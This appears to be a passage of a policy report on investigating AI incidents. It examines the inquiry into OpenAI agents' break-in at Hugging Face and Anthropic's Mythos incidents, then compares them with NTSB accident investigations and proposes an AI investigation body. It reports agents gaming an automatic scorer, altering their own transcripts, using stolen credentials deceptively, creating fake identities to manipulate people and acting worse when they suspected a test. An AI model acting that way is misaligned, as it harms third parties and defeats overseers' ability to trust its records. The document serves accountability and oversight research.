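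Simulated tests have a more basic problem in this case, because suspecting a test seems to have made the models behave worse. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in the exercise, it had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Researchers often worry about the opposite effect, that models behave better when they suspect a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that awareness of being tested influenced a substantive choice in 32% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, a low rate of harm in a simulation is hard to apply to real systems.

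### What outsiders can check

Some critics think asking what Claude believed is the wrong approach. One commenter on Hua's post argued that a model under pressure to complete a task may deceive itself, so a perfect reading of its internal state could show that it really believed it was in a simulation. Such a reading would be evidence against deliberate lying but wouldn't excuse the model, because biased reasoning could still have produced the belief. Running the model on edited transcripts avoids part of this problem by measuring what it does when the evidence changes.

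Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, with light redactions. Readers can check whether the quoted reasoning is typical, and whether there were only three times when the model treated evidence as a sign of the real internet. Researchers can also edit the transcript and try it on other models. Repeating Anthropic's main experiment requires access to Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners. The readings of the model's internal activity are harder still to check, because that requires access to its internals.

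The transcripts of the other three incidents remain private. Anthropic said in July that this was to protect the affected organisations. A day after publishing the September assessment, Anthropic corrected its statement that the internal research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried several but entered only one. Readers had no transcript in which they could have found the error.

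## Independent researchers working inside the company

Outsiders can check a company's interpretation of its private transcripts only if the company shows them the transcripts. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three researchers into its offices to study the break-in at Hugging Face. Two of them, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

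### The terms

On 29 July OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions METR had published the day before as a guide for such inquiries.

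The agreement left out three other topics in METR's guide: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

OpenAI set the period the researchers would examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal service that day. Checking this was outside the researchers' scope. In practice they could examine a shorter period, because nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later and only one is from before 6 July. For the earlier days, they had OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

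The questions also did not cover OpenAI's own decisions. On 27 June, within the agreed dates, OpenAI's staff advised that there was no need to stop a test whose agents were using a message board. None of the questions covered this advice, so the researchers could study what the agents did but not why OpenAI let them continue.

METR took no fee, but the researchers accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth. The credits are less of an inducement than cash because the researchers used them to search OpenAI's data. The researchers were free to describe the scope and terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

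### How the evidence grew

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It ended up inviting the researchers back twice, for six days in all.

| Visit | Main evidence | State of the inquiry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI; the full message board, late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and message board | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but most of the attack still missing |
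| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Nearly complete record of the agents that used the board |

The message board consisted of about 1.2 million entries because agents had split files into many pieces. The researchers reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

After the first visit, the researchers sent OpenAI a proposal for wider data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because collecting the rest would take much longer. The researchers then measured how much was missing. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. When they searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, they found three. OpenAI repeated the test with roughly 300 messages about the attack and could trace only 25% of them to the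 transcripts it had provided. It then supplied a much larger set.

The way OpenAI chose the early transcripts probably explains much of the gap. Its staff had searched for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and such a search can easily miss agents that organised or supported the work. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and collected the transcripts of agents that interacted with the main message board during the test.

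The larger set led the researchers to correct their account of events as well as their numbers. They had assumed that a word they kept seeing on the board named a phase in a joint project. It was usually the name of an agent that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. They also discovered that some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the researchers would have treated those transcripts as intact in their report.

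### Tracing 100 messages

The researchers repeated their test on the final set, using 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the exact action that had written each message. It found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. (The itemised results add up to 101, so they contain a slip or a double count, but this makes no practical difference.)

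Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports. With one author missing out of 100, the highest missing share p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves:

(1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.05

This gives about 4.7%, so the agents in the set could account for as little as 95% of the messages. The researchers estimate that the transcripts record a smaller share of activity, a bit over 90%, because some transcripts stop early and others lost material when an agent's environment restarted. The 93 exact matches give a 95% interval of about 86% to 97%, which is consistent with that estimate.

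The test starts from messages on the board, and OpenAI selected the final transcripts based on use of the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would therefore probably be missing from both the test results and the transcripts. Agents exchanged some files through other services, though the researchers' searches suggest that this was a small share of their communication. The researchers' totals are best read as counts of agents that used the main board.

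### What the researchers concluded

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI analyst labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in solutions or other agents' runs in 89. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other runs for about 30%.

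OpenAI's first account was therefore incomplete but had some basis. The percentages are rough because the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. An agent might have wanted another agent's run because it contained an answer, or because it showed how the scorer had treated an answer.

The researchers also described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had not published. Each agent was clearly instructed to use only one specific flaw in its target program, and was warned that it would fail if it used another approach. These instructions are better evidence than the single line of reasoning in OpenAI's blog post against Alex Stamos's claim that the model was doing what it was asked. But the agents also sent one another requests on the board and may have treated these as instructions. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught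 the agents to collaborate in certain cases. That might help explain why so many joined in, but the agreement didn't let the independent researchers investigate this.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

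### Using one of the models involved as an analyst

To read every transcript in six days, the three people would each have had to get through about 72 a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack.

These analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent that had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers expect they missed other errors.

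The researchers found no case in which an analyst lied, but said they could not rule it out. There is better evidence of a more ordinary bias, which is that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Its summaries may therefore have been too generous. One of Anthropic's monitors had a similar weakness when it read Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation. Giving a sample of transcripts to an unrelated model would be a useful check. OpenAI could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines and avoid sending confidential data to a competitor.

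The researchers couldn't run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own staff couldn't use it either. So the researchers couldn't resample it the way Anthropic resampled its own models. Their conclusion about motive depends on what the agents wrote, which may leave out some of the reasons they acted as they did.

Some of the records are also unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had altered what the record shows. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed at least one alteration the researchers knew about. The alterations they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not human readers. The researchers doubt they missed much larger alterations, since they would expect to have seen some of intermediate size. That is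 reasonable, but their count would not include an alteration that left no trace.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held the board. The researchers saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent had checked a clock, then tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough to show when hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, but claims that one agent made a discovery shortly before another need more care.

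### How independent the inquiry was

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied every transcript and could remove material from the report. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the researchers paraphrased others in brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, it redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

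OpenAI's comments were not limited to secrets, and the researchers edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. They also admit in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

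The admission is a good reason to trust the researchers' honesty, but it doesn't show which passages they softened. Any softening probably affected how they described OpenAI, because they had little reason to be lenient about the agents. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the report's warm remarks about OpenAI's cooperation. A list of the changes OpenAI asked for would have let readers judge this.

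The researchers' report and OpenAI's are also not fully independent of each other. Both rely on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI drew partly on the researchers' work. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Where the two reports agree, both could be repeating an error in OpenAI's records. Hugging Face's logs are a better check. Hugging Face says it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time.

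The investigators also have their own views. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post published the same week, Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot". Someone with that view may be inclined to see sophisticated teamwork in confused messages. The report guards against this by warning that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Whether limited access is worth having

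Critics think the team was too small and its terms too narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as US air crash investigators, required by law if companies won't grant them voluntarily.

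The inquiry also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading companies' agents, including escapes from test environments and fabricated results. These cases gave investigators an obvious reason to ask about a wider pattern, but OpenAI's terms excluded that question.

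Wijk and colleagues reply that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable and that the inquiry "sets an excellent precedent". Their access produced findings that nobody could have obtained from public traces, and OpenAI expanded it when they showed that the data were incomplete. Companies also gave outside researchers more time afterwards. In an October project listed by METR, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, which covered some of the safeguards excluded in August. But a precedent can also make it normal for the company under investigation to set the questions and edit the answers.

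### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The agreement runs for eight weeks. Both sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

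These terms address several weaknesses of the OpenAI inquiry. Eight weeks gives METR time to read more transcripts and check the work of AI analysts. A wider date range could help it find out whether the four incidents were part of a pattern. METR will also study the incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had not yet examined in depth.

In late November, METR's list of updates showed no report on the incidents, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the August report on OpenAI. METR published other work on Anthropic in October and November, under very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it removed nothing.

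Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, said the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. This deeper access came with more secrecy. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

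If an incident report had redactions on that scale, readers would have to trust METR's judgment. Cotra (2026) criticises this kind of dependence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Her argument applies to an outside evaluator's private evidence as much as to a company's.

Some critics doubt that METR should have this role. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The article quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor would have to avoid many such ties.

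Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably has little need for Anthropic's money. Financial independence does not answer the objections about friendships and authority. Few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, so a complete ban on social ties might leave hardly anyone to do it. Publishing each investigator's ties and including someone from outside the field would be more practical.

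### An incident in the UK institute's own tests

An outside body can also learn about an incident by running the test in which it happens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes agents creating fake human identities and using them to manipulate people into giving help or access.

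Moody counts this among three incidents in which agents evaded containment. That is misleading about how the model got online, because Anthropic says the institute deliberately gave it internet access. The misconduct was what the model did once online. The institute had also run the model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as Anthropic had in its own tests.

The institute's account is useful because it came from a separate organisation using a different test. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompts falsely stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, which may have encouraged it to treat real systems as simulated. Such an error is unlikely to explain its behaviour in the institute's test, which included internet access by design. The UK incident therefore supports Anthropic's later view that the model itself was partly at fault.

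The institute doesn't sell Claude, so it had less reason than Anthropic to protect the model's reputation. But it was reporting on a test it had designed and supervised, and it had its own reputation as a careful tester to protect. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and said it would analyse the transcripts separately, which would let a party with different interests check the institute's account.

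## What accident investigation bodies do and what would carry over to AI

OpenAI chose the dates and questions for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and it could remove material from the researchers' report. After a plane crash, a public accident investigation body makes those decisions, and it does not assign legal blame.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It had 416 employees in September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Congress created the Board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it from the department in 1974. The Board can't regulate transport or start enforcement action.

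Many other countries have similar bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common rules for them in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Annex 13 states that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents.

### One investigation from start to finish

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

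An investigation starts with notification. US rules require an aircraft's operator to tell the NTSB about an accident immediately. Under Annex 13, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation and notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built. Each of those countries can appoint a representative to take part. Canada, where the jet was designed, therefore had a right to join.

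The next step is to secure the evidence. The operator must preserve the flight recorders, wreckage and other records. In this case, the evidence included the helicopter, which crews lifted from the Potomac River on 6 February, and the recorders from both aircraft.

The Board then appoints parties, which are organisations whose staff or products were involved and that can supply technical experts. The parties to this investigation included the Army, the airline, the air traffic controllers' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Their experts work in groups under an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party, and parties can't release information before the Board does. In 2024 the Board cut off Boeing's access to its files on another accident after the company shared details with reporters.

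The groups collect facts before anyone decides on a cause. The helicopter was above the 200-foot limit for its route, but the crew may not have been careless. When investigators tested three helicopters from the same battalion, the main altimeters read 80 to 130 feet too low, so the crew may have thought they were flying lower than they were. Investigators need a second record to confirm an altimeter reading, and the same is true of an agent's transcript.

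The Board can recommend changes before an investigation ends. In March 2025 it found that the airspace design posed an "intolerable risk" and issued urgent recommendations. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. That summer the Board held a three-day, 33-hour public hearing and opened a public docket, an online file of the factual reports, interviews and test results.

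The parties don't take part in the final analysis, but each can submit proposed findings. The Board's staff draft the report, and the members vote on it in public. The members adopted the report's recommendations on 27 January 2026, and the final version followed on 17 February, 384 days after the collision. The NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

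The report also states a probable cause, a short conclusion that ranks the causes. The Board's first cause was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on data about the danger. The data existed because airspace systems record near misses. The Board had counted 15,214 occasions in about three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came closer together than they should have.

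The last step is following up on recommendations. The Department of Transportation must answer each one within 90 days, but it can refuse to adopt it. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB rejected the FAA's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations. One of the 11 concerned equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said it could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before they collided with the helicopter, and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

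The Board can press Congress to act. The NTSB (2026) wrote to a House committee that it couldn't support the first version of a bill responding to the accident, and the committee's leaders then revised the bill. But the House and Senate still had competing bills in July, as Ryan (2026) reports in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. So an investigation can establish the causes of an accident without anyone fixing them.

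### The laws that make it work

The NTSB can inspect property and records, and it can subpoena documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the Board can ask a federal court to order it to comply. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general, after consulting the Board's chair, decides that the accident may have been a crime.

US law separates investigation from blame partly by barring the use of the Board's report, including the probable cause, in lawsuits for damages. A victim's family can still use the investigators' factual reports in court. Companies can therefore help explain an accident without the Board's conclusions being used against them in those lawsuits. This arrangement would have been useful in OpenAI's case, where lawyers reportedly shaped the company's own inquiry.

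Independence from the regulator matters just as much. If the NTSB still belonged to the Department of Transportation, it would have had to blame another part of its own department for the Washington collision. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them.

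### The Uber crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the city's police chief said the crash would have been hard for a human or a computer to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. A dark video from the car's camera seemed to support this.

But the car's recorded data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, despite the darkness. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and had disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built in. Volvo later simulated 20 variations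 of the crash with its own system switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

The safety driver told investigators that she had been watching the self-driving system's display. Her phone records and video from inside the car showed that her phone had distracted her. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor.

Uber supplied the data, and its engineers helped to interpret it. The Board controlled the questions and the published account, which included design choices that embarrassed the company. The Tempe police also corrected the first account. After investigating further, they concluded in June 2018 that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

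### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met several regulators the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired, found in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems in some meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and those in the meetings didn't mention it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor judgment and hostility to regulators rather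 than a plan to deceive.

Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The NTSB doesn't have to investigate every road accident, and it didn't lead this inquiry. The DMV, unlike the NTSB, had the power to suspend Cruise's permits. It did so on 24 October, and the law firm's inquiry followed. The published explanation therefore came from a firm that Cruise had chosen and paid, although the firm had a strong incentive to be thorough because regulators could compare its report with their own records.

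### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. Microsoft reported in September that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined the intrusion. The government had modelled this board of government officials and private-sector experts on the NTSB (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). The board's April 2024 report revealed that Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft admitted to the board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct its public post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the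 board. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

For about four months, customers relied on an explanation that Microsoft knew was wrong. The board couldn't compel Microsoft to give evidence, but it could keep asking questions and then publish the answers. According to Lawfare, the board also found that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

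The board lost its members before it could finish its next investigation, into the hacking of at least nine US telecommunications companies by a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon. In January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, giving "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A former member told Axios that any new members would probably have to start from scratch (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025).

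In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to reinstate the board. The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* quotes their complaint that the dismissals were depriving the public of a fuller account of the hacks. According to Lawfare, the administration kept the executive order that had created the board but had appointed no new members when the article was published. Because the board existed by presidential order, the government could dismiss its members with a memo, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

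### Proposals for an AI counterpart

Proposals for AI differ over whether to copy the NTSB's investigations or only its incident reporting. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports, probably run by the government's standards agency. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, proposals have moved towards investigation. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bill that members of both parties proposed in November, after a run of technology outages. Other members of Congress want hearings, or briefings that bring together developers, independent experts and officials.

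The bill would cover both cybersecurity and AI. That makes sense for incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators needed to understand both the intrusion and the model's behaviour. But a combined board could easily favour security questions, such as how an agent got in, over the harder question of why it tried to break in.

**Staff.** A full-time staff would be better than a part-time panel, because the Cyber Safety Review Board took a few years to settle how it worked, according to Axios's source. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent foundation with members from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law, and an industry that uses AI. The foundation would assess companies' answers about who can stop a model, not investigate accidents. The same mix of backgrounds could still suit a small investigation board, since few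 of its members would depend on AI companies for work.

Annex 13 requires an investigation of every accident, which it defines as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing, between the time anyone boards to fly and the time everyone has left. By contrast, officials chose which cases the Cyber Safety Review Board took. President Biden's order directed the board to start with the SolarWinds hack of 2020, but it never reviewed that hack. An AI body could have a fixed rule like Annex 13's, for instance that it must open a case whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's live systems. This rule would have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. It wouldn't have covered PocketOS, where the agent deleted its own user's data, so the body would also need discretion to take other cases.

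*The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a 2026 paper from The Future Society, a policy organisation, that calls for a legal right of access to incident data. *The Law of Stop* contrasts this with the EU's scientific panel on AI, whose experts can raise concerns but can't independently compel access. EU law requires providers to investigate their own incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for providers of AI systems to report their conclusions.

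A US bill on emergency shutdowns goes further on preserving evidence. It would require companies to keep forensic records for investigators, including a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Without the weights, nobody can re-run the model that caused an incident, and the outside researchers at OpenAI had to work without re-running the model.

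The NTSB's budget gives an idea of what an AI investigation body would cost. The NTSB asked for $145 million for 2027 to pay for the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, or about $326,000 each, including laboratories, travel and offices. At that rate, an AI body with 40 staff would cost about $13 million a year, or $26 million if its experts cost twice as much. METR alone recently raised more than twice the higher figure. Congress could fund the body through taxes or a levy on AI companies. The law would have to fix the amount of the levy so that a company couldn't withhold money from a body investigating it.

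### How far the comparison with aviation holds

There are already more AI incidents than any board could investigate in depth. OpenAI alone has notified dozens of third parties. Aviation has the same problem. The NTSB handles more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, and in 2025 it sent investigators to 242, fewer than one in five. About 20 pages of its annual report list accidents, mainly on railways, as investigations it didn't complete. It still adopted 1,436 reports that year. An AI body could similarly write short reports on most incidents and study a few in depth.

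An AI incident investigation body would first need to decide what counts as one case. A flight has a clear beginning and end, but the Hugging Face incident has no single starting date. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether repeated failures of the same model count as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread over many separate deployments. Investigators could group cases by suspected fault and regroup them when the evidence changes, but this would make any official count of incidents hard to interpret.

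The evidence in AI incidents is also more private and easier to lose. A crash leaves wreckage that other people can see, but an AI company may be the only one that knows its agent did anything. A transcript created on the day of the Washington collision and kept for 30 days would have been deleted almost a year before the NTSB published its final report. The duty to preserve evidence therefore matters more for AI than for aviation, and it has to begin when a company suspects an incident, before any investigator contacts it.

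Speed also matters because a company may replace a model several times during a year-long investigation, so findings about one version could arrive too late to be useful. Findings about harnesses, monitoring and training methods stay useful longer. The NTSB set a good precedent by issuing urgent recommendations about six weeks after the collision, before naming a probable cause.

An AI investigator can resample the model, whereas an aviation investigator cannot repeat a collision with the same crew. Copies of a model also run in thousands of places, so explaining one fault well may prevent harm in all of them. The same is true of aircraft types. When the NTSB found that a Boeing 737-9 had left the factory without four bolts that should have secured a door panel, the finding mattered to every airline flying the type. But the harness and permissions around an AI model will differ between customers,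 so a fault that appears in one deployment may not appear in another.

The NTSB can't employ specialists in every engine, so its party system was designed to let it use the manufacturer's specialists while keeping them under its control. AI expertise is also concentrated in the companies that build the systems. Under a similar arrangement, OpenAI's engineers could explain training records to investigators without choosing which transcripts the investigators see.

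The party system works best when the parties have opposing interests. An airline's experts will notice if a manufacturer's experts leave out a design fault. Hugging Face could have been the opposing party in the OpenAI investigation, because it had its own logs and good reason to check OpenAI's account. If an incident never left a company's own systems, there might be no such party, and investigators would need to bring in experts from universities, other developers or groups such as METR.

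Aviation's international rules would be harder to copy. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki and breached an Australian government site. If Annex 13 applied to AI, Germany and Australia could each have led an inquiry into the events there, and the United States, as the country of design, would have had a right to take part. But Annex 13 belongs to a treaty that obliges governments to cooperate, and no AI treaty does this. Governments might also refuse to share details of a model they consider important to national security.

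The largest gap may be in recording near misses. The Board could show that the danger in Washington was long-standing because aviation systems had recorded thousands of close encounters. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI. An investigation body that saw only the worst incidents would have trouble telling a rare failure from a common one that had finally caused harm.

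### Objections and alternatives

An AI investigation body could publish only the relevant parts of an agent's transcript in its public docket, as the NTSB does with cockpit voice recordings. Companies can reasonably worry that a full transcript might reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to break into a system. The body, not the company, would need to make the final decision about what to publish and explain what kind of material it had withheld.

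Capture, in which a body comes to serve the industry it examines, is a harder problem because so few people have the skills to investigate. A RAND study of the NTSB, published around 2000, warned that parties to an investigation are often the companies that victims later sue. The Cyber Safety Review Board had current industry employees as members, which raised similar doubts when it examined a competitor of their employers. Recusal, where a member steps aside from a case, helps with direct conflicts but not when most of the staff hope to work for an AI company later. Only good pay and long appointments are likely to reduce that problem.

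A new body could also duplicate the work of others. After the Hugging Face break-in, police, cybersecurity agencies and several committees of Congress could all have claimed a reason to investigate. In transport, the NTSB avoids this problem because it has legal priority over other agencies, and an AI body would need the same priority. Otherwise a company would face several sets of questions, and its lawyers would have good reason to keep its staff from answering freely.

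Some proposals would avoid creating a new body. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) argues that India should give the job in telecoms to an existing organisation, such as the Telecom Regulatory Authority, to avoid fragmented governance. That regulator would know the networks and could penalise companies that didn't report. The approach suits incidents in which an AI system mismanages a phone network or, as with Uber, drives a car. It works less well for general-purpose agents, because no sector regulator is responsible for an agent that breaks into a website during a test. A regulator may also have approved the system that failed, and would then be investigating its own decision.

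Private bodies are another option. *The Law of Stop* describes a pilot that Connecticut plans to run from 2027 to 2030, in which the state can approve up to five organisations to check whether AI models meet safety standards. These organisations could build up expertise, but checking models against a standard is different from explaining an incident that the standard didn't anticipate.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | California DMV | METR at OpenAI |
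|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that there will be an inquiry? | The law, for aviation accidents | Government officials | The regulator | The company |
| Can it compel evidence? | Yes | No | It can suspend a permit | No |
| Who controls the published text? | The Board | The board | The regulator | The researchers, subject to company redactions |
| Can it order changes? | No | No | Yes | No |

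Voluntary review has the clear advantage of already existing. METR's researchers were inside OpenAI nine days after the company disclosed its part in the break-in, while Congress was still discussing bills. A company can also give reviewers more access than a cautiously written law would require. But it can grant access for the incidents it is willing to explain and refuse it for the others, and an outsider can't tell how the two groups differ.

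A public body would face outside pressure too. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August that the five-member Board would be down to three in October unless somebody filled a seat. The president nominates the members, so a government that dislikes a board's findings can leave its seats empty. An AI body would face the same risk, probably sooner, because it would investigate some of the country's most valuable companies without the NTSB's decades of public trust.

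## Legal duties to report and official inquiries

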